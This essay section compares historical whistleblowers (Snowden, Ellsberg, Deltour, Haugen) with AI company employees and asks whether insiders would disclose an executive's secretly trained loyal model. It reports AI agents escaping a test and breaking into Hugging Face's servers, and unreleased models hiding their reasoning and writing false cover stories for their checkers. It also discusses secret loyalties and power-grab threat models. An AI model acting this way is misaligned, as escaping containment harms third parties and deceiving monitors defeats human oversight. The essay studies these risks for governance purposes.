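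In his first published explanation, in *Edward Snowden* (Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras, 2013), he didn't mention Clapper. He traced his doubts to Geneva, where the CIA posted him in 2007 and where he realised he was "part of something that was doing far more harm than good". He thought about leaking secrets then but decided against it, partly because he hoped Barack Obama would bring reform and partly because most CIA secrets were about people, whom a leak might endanger. The risk to people he could picture was therefore a reason to keep quiet, and he found it easier to disclose secrets about machines and systems.

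The best evidence of Edward Snowden's motives is probably the note he sent with the first documents, since he wrote it before he had a public reputation to defend. In it, he said he hoped to reveal a system of "secret law, unequal pardon and irresistible executive powers". These complaints are about power, and none mentions a victim.

Snowden was also worried about the future. In the June 2013 video transcribed as Rap Genius' *Interview On NSA Whistleblowing*, he predicted that a new leader would one day use a crisis to "flip the switch", and that the people would be unable to resist the resulting "turnkey tyranny". Greenwald and colleagues report that once he believed the surveillance would soon be irrevocable, it was only a matter of time before he acted. His fear is close to the fear of a power grab, in which someone may later misuse a tool of control built now. His case also suggests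 that an insider may feel more urgency about a future harm he expects to be permanent.

Snowden did eventually come across a particular person under surveillance, but only after he had copied his files and taken a new job to see one more program. He found the records of an Indonesian engineer whom the agency was watching because he had applied for a post at an Iranian university. The records included home videos of the man with his young son. According to the London Review of Books, the videos reminded Snowden of his own father and made him realise that the leak would separate him from his family for good. The engineer was the one victim Snowden could see, but he found the records too late for them to explain his decision.

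A known victim did seem to matter to Snowden's audience. ARD's interviewer remarked that nothing had annoyed the German government more than the tapping of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, which linked unseen surveillance to a person the public recognized. An insider who discloses a secret loyalty might also find it hard to interest officials or reporters without an identifiable victim, even if he did not need one as a motive.

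### Daniel Ellsberg and the lies about Vietnam

Ellsberg had worked on the Vietnam War at the Pentagon and at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised it. In 1971 he released the Pentagon Papers, a secret history that, according to ScheerPost (2017), showed the government knew the war was basically unwinnable and had lied about it. His case is mixed because the government was deceiving the whole public while particular people were dying.

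Ellsberg's own explanation does not separate the two motives. In *Secrecy & Whistleblowing*, he describes the 7,000 pages in his safe as evidence that four presidents had lied "to conceal plans and actions of mass murder". He then decided to stop concealing that evidence himself. For a decade he had followed what he calls the sacred code of the insider, under which anyone who publicly challenged powerful men would lose their confidence.

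Ellsberg has recalled that a newspaper story prompted his decision, on the morning of 30 September 1969, to copy the papers in his safe. The Army had dropped murder charges against eight soldiers suspected of killing Thai Khac Chuyen, a Vietnamese double agent. Although the case had an identifiable victim, Ellsberg remembered noticing that everyone from a sergeant up to the president seemed to have lied about it. He saw the same pattern in the papers, on a far larger scale. The killing surely mattered to him as well, since by then he thought of the whole war as murder, but he had read about the case many times during weeks of press coverage without deciding to copy anything.

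Ellsberg phoned Tony Russo, a former RAND colleague who would help him copy the papers and share the risk. Interviewing Vietnamese prisoners and defectors had turned Russo against the war. Ellsberg, who had never knowingly met a member of the Vietnamese communist movement, changed his mind about the war's legitimacy that summer by reading the earliest volumes of the secret history.

Other people's example also mattered to Ellsberg, as it did to the students in Palermo who saw others refuse. According to Diendan's *Leak of the Pentagon Papers*, a speech in August 1969 by Randy Kehler, who was about to go to prison for resisting the draft, convinced Ellsberg that he wasn't doing enough. Ellsberg also recalls, in *Nuclear Hero’s “Crime” Was Making Us Safer*, that when he told Russo about the lying in the study, Russo answered, "You ought to put that out." He says he never heard anyone else who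 had held a top secret clearance suggest that.

Ellsberg's idea of complicity is broader than most. He argues in *Secrecy, Whistleblowing* that wrongful secret-keeping is the most widespread form of complicity, because many more people keep the secrets than give the orders or carry them out. If he is right, the engineer becomes complicit just by reading the log and keeping it to himself, even if he had no part in the training. That would give him a personal reason to act even if no one has suffered yet. Many people would find this too demanding, though. And an engineer who can't tell whether the log shows a secret loyalty may not feel he is hiding anything.

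### Antoine Deltour and a harm that was legal

From 2008 to 2010, Deltour was an auditor in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC. He copied hundreds of confidential tax rulings, in which the Luxembourg authorities approved arrangements that helped multinational companies pay less tax. The publication of these rulings in 2014 became known as LuxLeaks. The harm was very diffuse. If an arrangement deprived the French government of 50 million euros, for example, the loss would be less than one euro per resident.

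The deals Deltour exposed were legal, according to The Brussels Times' *LuxLeaks*. When an interviewer raised this in Transparency International EU's *Life as a whistleblower*, he replied that their legality was open to debate, since the European Commission had condemned some of the rulings. But he had copied the files years before those decisions.

He seems to have acted mainly because he disliked the system and his own part in it. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which published the documents, reports that he was disillusioned with the tax system and said he had acted "by conviction" from the start. Lara Marlowe of the *Irish Times* quotes him as saying, "I didn't want to contribute to that." This is a reason to hope that insiders would disclose a secret loyalty, which might also be technically legal.

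His account may simplify what happened. Marlowe quotes him as saying that he found the rulings while copying training documents before leaving the firm, and that he copied them without a plan because their content dismayed him. But Accounting Today's *PwC Whistleblower Needed a Smoke before Giving Up LuxLeaks Data* reports that he was not fully aware of what he had found, and that he had about 45,000 pages within half an hour. That is 25 pages a second, so he can have read only a tiny part before deciding to take them all. He may well have been dismayed by what he glimpsed and understood the rest later.

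Copying the files was also a much smaller step than disclosing them. Deltour first took what he had learned to campaign groups, which did nothing with it, perhaps because they found the harm too abstract or the documents too technical. In 2012 he gave the rulings to a French journalist, and another two years passed before the public saw them. The Luxembourg authorities then charged him with theft and other offences. Deltour was willing to disclose, but he had evidence of a diffuse harm for years before anyone used it effectively.

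### Frances Haugen and a lost friend

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 and left in May 2021 with a large collection of internal documents. According to TIME, they showed that the company was often aware of the harms it contributed to, including misinformation and damage to teenagers' mental health. She gave them to Jeff Horwitz, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and filed complaints with the American authorities.

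Of these four people, Frances Haugen had the clearest personal link to a victim. She had watched a friend come to believe online conspiracy theories. *Frances Haugen, the whistleblower determined to temper Facebook* (The Jakarta Post, 2021) quotes her as saying, "It's one thing to study misinformation, it's another to lose someone to it." This fits the idea that a diffuse harm becomes more compelling when it has an identifiable victim.

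But she lost the friend before she joined the company. Fortune (2021) reports that the loss was why she asked to work against misinformation, so it explains her choice of job better than her decision to disclose. The trigger for disclosing came later, when Facebook dissolved its Civic Integrity team, which worked on harms to elections and public debate. *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022) transcribes a conversation in which she said she contacted Horwitz that same day. She took the team's dissolution as a sign that the company had lost the will to change and needed outside help. Pierson had likewise gone to regulators once he lost faith in Boeing.

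Haugen also insisted in that conversation that her disclosures were not about teenagers. She believed that 10 or 20 million lives were at stake over the next 20 years, mostly in poorer countries where Facebook was practically the whole internet and did little to keep people safe. She said she could never forgive herself if she did nothing and those people died, and that she would rather go to prison for ten years and be able to sleep at night.

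She gave no calculation for those numbers, and by then she had spent a year campaigning on the subject, which could have changed what she remembered as her main reason. If her account is accurate, though, she acted largely for future, statistical victims on other continents. The research on helping would suggest the opposite, since donors gave more to their own group. But her account fits Khan and colleagues' finding that people who expect to regret their silence are more willing to report.

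She thought her colleagues cared about the same people she did. They knew about a danger that might kill many, but they also knew that each departure would leave one fewer good person working on it. Concern for victims can therefore keep an insider quiet as well as make her speak. A member of an AI company's alignment team could easily reason that he protects the public better by keeping his job.

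### Harm already done and harm still feared

All four were reporting something that had already begun to affect the public, as the table shows.

| Insider | Harm already under way | Harm still feared | What took the place of a particular victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden | Collection of data on everyone | Permanent control by a future leader | A broken constitutional limit, and his own part in the system |
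| Ellsberg | Deaths in Vietnam and lies about the war | More years of war | Official lies, and his own secret-keeping |
| Deltour | Lost tax revenue | Further losses | Unwillingness to contribute to a system he rejected |
| Haugen | Misinformation and harm to teenagers | Mass deaths abroad | A lost friend, expected regret, and lost faith in the company |

None of these cases is therefore a precedent for exposing a power grab before it has harmed anyone. Ellsberg is the weakest comparison, because people were dying every week while he copied the papers. Snowden and Haugen come closer, since both said the worst was still to come. But Snowden could show that the NSA was already intercepting people's communications, whereas the engineer can show only that a model would obey one man if he asked it to do something terrible.

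The engineer might still have some of the same motives, depending on how the leaders went about it. A secret loyalty is a deception from the start. If the executive had also assured the board or a regulator that no model had hidden loyalties, the engineer could use the log to expose a lie without having to predict a coup. An insider who objected to a workforce of AI systems that was openly loyal to management would be more like Deltour, with no lie to expose and only his own judgement that something legal was wrong.

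A fairly easy way for companies and legislators to make disclosure more likely is to ban secret loyalties in writing and require executives to sign a statement about them. Insiders could then report a broken rule or a false statement long before there was a victim.

### Rare people or a common motive

Perhaps these four were unusual. Snowden gave up a salary of roughly $200,000 and a home in Hawaii. According to SecurityWeek, Snowden's colleagues did not appear shocked after Clapper's testimony, and Snowden compared getting used to small wrongs to a frog being slowly boiled. Haugen said she hadn't understood "what an anomaly I was psychologically" until she left Facebook. If only unusual people disclose diffuse harms, an AI company might not employ such a person, or might not let that person see the evidence.

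The House Intelligence Committee described Snowden less favorably, as a disgruntled employee who quarrelled with his supervisors and never raised legal or moral concerns with officials. Even if that were true, it would do little to support the pessimistic argument, because someone can also act on a grudge without having an identifiable victim in mind.

The insiders mostly reject the idea that they are special. Snowden said in the 2013 video that he was "not different from anybody else". He thought his job set him apart, because a systems administrator sees far more than other employees, who might come across one or two disturbing things in a whole career. Deltour told Transparency International EU that many people in finance go home feeling they have compromised their ethics, and that there are "thousands of potential whistleblowers". When Haugen called herself an anomaly, she meant that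 she was unusually calm, which she attributed to living with her parents for six months and being able to talk to them. She wanted people to treat her as the first of many. Some of this could be modesty, and campaigners have a reason to say that anyone could do the same.

Both readings may be right if the motive is common but public disclosure is rare. In the federal survey, many civil servants reported waste, but only 0.6% of those who saw wrongdoing went to the news media. Companies also hire people with this motive for some teams. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle in which technology companies hire idealistic people to build safeguards and gradually cut their funding, after which some of them speak out. It gives Haugen as an example.

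The rarity of disclosure matters less when more people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.6% chance of going to the press and decides independently. If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one will talk is 99.8%. If only ten know, it is about 6%, and each of them would need a nearly 7% chance of talking to make a disclosure as likely as not. Real people influence one another, and going to the press over a secret loyalty might be riskier than it was for most civil servants. Still, the calculation shows why a few principled people could be enough to expose mass surveillance or a social network's internal research, but not a training run that only a handful of staff knew about.

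Haugen could collect so much material because Facebook let employees read documents from teams they had never worked for, including a presentation by Instagram's leaders. She told Horwitz that some former colleagues probably blame her for ending that openness, and he answered that it had been disappearing before she acted.

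## What AI lab employees have said about future harm and concentrated control

Employees of AI companies have warned for several years about harm that would fall on everyone, mostly in the future. They would also have to be the ones to expose a power grab, so their record is more relevant to the engineer's problem than the records of donors, civil servants or aircraft inspectors. But nearly all of them have warned that humans could lose control of AI, and very few have objected to how much control one person might gain through it.

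### The letter of June 2024

When Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that he refused, although this put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

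That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They warned of dangers ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction, but gave few details. Platformer found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the accompanying *New York Times* article: that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it.

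The signatories blamed their confidentiality agreements for this, and they may have been right. Fear probably mattered too, since the four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Sayidali and colleagues add that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and that the risks these employees feared weren't illegal yet.

The firmest facts to come out that spring were about the exit agreements, which the news site Vox had reported in May. The victims were easy to identify because they were the departing employees. Staff produced documents about a wrong done to people they knew, and only generalities about a danger to everyone. This is consistent with the pessimistic argument, but a contract is also much easier to prove than a reckless attitude, since anyone asked to sign one could show it to a reporter. We can't tell from this episode whether the victims or the evidence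 made the difference.

### Resignations, leaks and dismissals in 2026

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving, and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

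The warnings an Anthropic researcher gave when he resigned contained little that was new. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". These impressions of his colleagues' attitudes may be accurate and important, but a regulator couldn't open a case based on them.

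Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

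David Robinson left OpenAI and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes him as the author of the safety reports for 12 launches. He thought AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and blamed their culture rather than a missing rule. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

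Anonymous staff have revealed more. On 1 September, the technology news site *The Information* reported worries inside OpenAI that a technique behind its Astra model would make the model harder to monitor. In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be sold safely. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people checking it. The report counts as a disclosure because it revealed facts about particular systems that the public could not examine, though the sources seem to have supplied descriptions rather than documents.

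Between these two reports, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak says the company told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his reply, "Talking to METR was my job."

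OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said publicly what each of them did. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, responded with an open letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which denies that they leaked the story to *The Information* or dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

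The table separates what these insiders revealed from what they feared.

| Speakers | New facts | Harm named | Position when they spoke | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and 12 others, June 2024 | Warning: almost none beyond the secrecy agreements | Inequality, misinformation, loss of control | Current and former staff, six of them unnamed | Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million |
| Sources for *The Information*, September 2026 | Disclosure: a technique used in Astra | A model that people can't monitor | Unnamed | None known |
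| Coxon, September 2026 | Warning: his view of attitudes at two companies | Loss of control, human extinction | Named, leaving | His job |
| Hubinger and Marks, September 2026 | Warning: their own estimates and the lack of a plan | Human extinction | Named, still employed | None known |
| Robinson, October 2026 | Warning: criticism of OpenAI's culture | Too little care with dangerous systems | Named, had left | His job |
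| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026 | Mostly an account of their own dismissal | Models that people can't monitor, less outside scrutiny | Named, already dismissed | Their jobs, though before they wrote |
| Mills's sources, November 2026 | Disclosure: deceptive reasoning in unreleased models, and debates about release | Loss of control | Unnamed, some still employed | None known |

Most people who gave their names issued warnings, while facts about secret models came mostly from anonymous sources. Coxon and Robinson gave up their jobs, but they would have lost those jobs by resigning silently too, so it is unclear what they lost by explaining why in public. Kokotajlo's case is the best evidence that an AI insider will risk a lot to warn about a diffuse future harm, because he could have protected his shares by signing a non-disparagement agreement.

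None of the rows describes a plan by named leaders to take power. Of the harms in these episodes, only the one to Hugging Face had already reached an identifiable victim, and insiders did not make it public. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) points out that OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI also kept quiet about another incident for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Some staff presumably knew about the break-in and may have trusted the company to announce it, but they did not go straight to the press even though the victim was identifiable.

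### When the speaker is also a victim

Coxon wrote of "our lives", and Hubinger spoke of all humans. If AI escapes human control and kills everyone, the dead will include the people who built it, their managers, their investors and their children. This makes loss of control unusual among diffuse harms, because every insider can identify specific people who would be victims, including themselves.

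Some insiders might do very well if an executive used a company's models to take over a government. Their shares could become enormously valuable, and the new ruler would need people who understood the systems. The executive could promise the engineer with the training log a safe and comfortable place under the new government, but nobody can credibly promise him that a runaway AI will spare him.

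Concern for their own survival is unlikely to explain why AI staff warn about loss of control. Suppose Coxon's posts lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, which would be a large effect for a few posts. If he valued his own life at $10 million, that reduction would be worth $10 to him, far less than a day's pay. Across the world's population, it would save about 8,000 lives on average. People who give up a job for that must care about others or about doing right, or hope for some other reward, such as attention.

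Being among the victims probably motivates disclosure less directly. It may make the danger easier to imagine, as it did for the Boeing insiders who pictured their own families on the plane. It also removes much of the conflict between loyalty and fairness, because an employee who warns about extinction is trying to save his colleagues too and can tell them so, whereas exposing a power grab may cost them a fortune.

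Loss of control also doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Coxon called the companies irresponsible, but he described people caught in a race. Hubinger could agree with him and still believe, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports, that Anthropic was "trying its best". Nobody could say that of an executive who had secretly trained a model to obey him.

Some executives have also warned about losing control of AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagined AI agents that earn money, buy computing power and spread beyond human control. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according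 to Nolan. An employee who warns about losing control of AI may therefore be repeating what his own chief scientist recently wrote, and can cite that in his defense. He could not do so if he accused the chief executive of planning a coup.

Coxon predicted that superhuman systems would soon "acquire real power and resources". He meant that the systems themselves would acquire them, though the phrase could be misread as describing a power grab by people. Hardly any of these warnings address who would give the orders if the systems obeyed.

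The remedy some insiders propose for loss of control could make a power grab easier. Mills reports a debate about keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling only limited products based on them. That might well protect the public from a dangerous model, but it would also give a few executives exclusive access, one of Forethought's three routes to a coup. An engineer who noticed this arrangement might assume that colleagues in safety had asked for it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", though the company was talking about safety in general, not about who controls the model.

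Employees who expect to be spared the harm may still share it. In Forethought's scenario, a company replaces all its employees before it seizes power, and a ruler who owed his position to a secret loyalty would have good reason to distrust the engineer who had read the log. An engineer who saw this would count himself among the victims, but he would have to work it out himself and disbelieve an employer who told him otherwise.

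### Objections to one person's control

A few OpenAI insiders have acted out of concern about concentrated control. The earliest case is from 2017, when OpenAI was a small non-profit and its founders were discussing how to raise more money. Elon Musk, then the main donor, wanted to be chief executive of a new company and own most of its shares. That September, Ilya Sutskever wrote to him on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". In the same email, he asked Sam Altman, who later became chief executive, why that title mattered so much to him. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

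The founders objected in writing to Musk that he could use AGI to become a dictator, even though he was funding their work. The harm was very abstract, since AGI did not exist and nobody could have named a person whom such a dictatorship would hurt.

But Sutskever and Brockman were also negotiating over their own positions. If Musk had less control, they would have more, so both principle and self-interest gave them reason to object. They also raised their objections to a proposal privately with the people who had made it, whereas the engineer would have to report something already under way to someone who could stop it.

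In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. This case came closer to disclosure, because executives had taken complaints about Altman to the board. In sworn testimony two years later, Ilya Sutskever said he had compiled a long memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Helen Toner, one of those directors, has said that two executives also gave the board documents about Altman's behaviour. She gave other reasons for the dismissal, including that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

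Senior staff gave evidence against Altman, a powerful leader, to the board, which had the authority to remove him. Their stated complaint was dishonesty, and no one publicly accused him of plotting to seize a government. Like Snowden and Ellsberg, these insiders could point to lies and did not need to predict who would suffer from them. The directors had another reason to care about candour, because they couldn't supervise a chief executive who misled them.

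After Altman's dismissal, according to Platformer, the vast majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and their shares would be worth millions if OpenAI became a more conventional company. He returned within five days. Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal, signed the employees' letter, and left OpenAI the following May.

This episode doesn't prove that AI staff will side with their leader whenever their shares are at stake, because the board told them almost nothing. They had to choose between a vague accusation and a man they knew, with their company apparently about to collapse. If the directors had published evidence of a model trained to obey Altman alone, the same employees might have reacted very differently. The episode does suggest that it isn't enough for an insider to persuade a board in private, because colleagues who can't see the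 evidence may undo the result.

In 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, Kokotajlo among them, filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit opposing a planned restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control over OpenAI's business. They argued that this control was essential to the company's mission, and that OpenAI had used the structure to recruit people like them. Several former employees also joined academics and campaigners in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The signatories objected that the plan would give a company with duties to its shareholders control of what might become the most powerful technology ever built, and would weaken the public's legal means of holding OpenAI to its purpose. In May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

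These people acted over a diffuse future harm that was entirely about control. They also had unusual advantages. OpenAI's charter had promised since 2018 to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", so they could appeal to the company's own commitment. The plan was public, and two public officials had the legal power to block it. The former employees contributed arguments and their experience of how the company recruited, which required much less of them than taking a training log from the company would have.

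The concentration of control these employees opposed was also more ordinary than a secret loyalty. They feared that investors and executives would escape a charity's supervision. That could make a power grab easier one day, but both sides can discuss a dispute about corporate structure openly, whereas a secret loyalty would not appear in a public filing that anyone could respond to.

### Asking the staff directly

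Surveys could show how AI employees who haven't spoken publicly think about reporting. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) covers a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares.

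The figure is much less informative than it looks. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so an employee who didn't correct an inflated sales claim counts the same as one who ignored a dangerous model. Someone who kept quiet in a meeting may still have reported the concern, since many people would rather tell a manager privately. The question also covered only silence when speaking up felt risky, so fear was almost bound to be the leading explanation. The federal survey asked a broader question, and civil servants worried more about proof than about retaliation. "AI workers" could include many people who have never worked with the kind of system that could help overthrow a government.

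*AI engineers know the ethical risks* (short title), a University of Manchester interview study, shows that recognizing ethical risks may not be the main difficulty.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) draws on conversations with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily point to problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. These are mostly present harms in ordinary products, so the engineers may not be as confident about spotting a problem in an odd training log.

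The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, has interviewed people at the leading AI companies. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that many of them don't know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One had never learned the procedures and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". This worry is reasonable, because asking how to report an executive can reveal that the employee has something to report. Another interviewee expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

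Employees have some reason to distrust the channels. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at any time, and they could lose large future payouts. One AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, sent the group a legal demand to stop a campaign about publishing details of whistleblowing systems.

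The October dismissals may have made this distrust worse, whatever the real reasons for them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month now justifies sudden dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They are hardly neutral, but an employee who can't tell which account is true still has to decide whether to call an outside evaluator. Balesni tested models for unintended goals and Korbak studied how to monitor models' reasoning, so people in jobs like theirs are among the most likely to notice a secret loyalty.

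AIWI and Coventry University are running a better survey, which invites staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer anonymous questions about their concerns, the barriers to speaking up and the channels they would use. AIWI has promised a report but does not seem to have published it yet. The staff who respond may be more willing to report concerns than their colleagues, since they trust a whistleblowing charity enough to take part. The survey could still be very useful if it gave half of them a case about a model that might escape and the other half a case about a model that secretly obeys an executive, with equally strong evidence in both. No published survey of AI staff seems to have made that comparison.

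### Practice with abstract harm, or only with alarm

The record of AI staff supports two quite different predictions about a power grab.

On the hopeful reading, AI company employees are unusually good at taking abstract harm seriously. Most employees in other industries never have to think about a catastrophe with no precedent, date or particular victim. At the leading AI companies, employees routinely discuss such a catastrophe over lunch, hundreds sign petitions about it, and some have resigned over it. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of one petition to pace AI development. If the pessimistic argument about what stops insiders from speaking were right, AI company employees should say very little about these risks, but many have spoken about them.

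A sceptic would say that expressing general alarm is easier than disclosing confidential evidence, so even repeated warnings do not show that an employee would disclose. Coxon did not have to prove anything, accuse anyone of a crime or take any documents. Signing a petition alongside hundreds of colleagues may take very little courage when the chief scientist is publishing similar worries. The engineer would have to reveal confidential evidence against someone who could dismiss him, and might have to do it alone.

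The sceptics are right that the warnings are weak evidence about rates, but they are less convincing about motives. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was expensive, and Sutskever's memo accused a named leader. The sources who talked to *The Information* and to Mills revealed facts their employers presumably wanted to keep secret, about harm that had mostly not happened. Given these cases, it is hard to conclude that AI insiders need an identifiable victim before they will act.

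Talking about extinction also doesn't necessarily prepare someone to recognise a coup. An employee who has worried for years about models escaping all human control may be reassured by a model that obeys someone. He may also keep quiet for strategic reasons. Korbak and colleagues say they had no motive to leak the story about Astra, because it undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits. A safety researcher who finds the training log could similarly hope to fix the problem through his relationships, and put off disclosure while he still has that hope.

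The habit of thinking about abstract harm may also be less common in the teams where it is most needed. Davidson thought that people in post-training would be best placed to create a secret loyalty, but most of the public warnings have come from people who work on safety or governance. Coxon, who researched how to train models, is an encouraging exception. But he also said that staff at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. If he is right, a colleague there might add the executive's data set to a training run without wondering what it was for.

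No employee of an AI company seems to have publicly accused a named leader of using the company's models to seize power. This does not show that employees would stay silent about such an attempt, because there would also be no accusations if no leader had tried.
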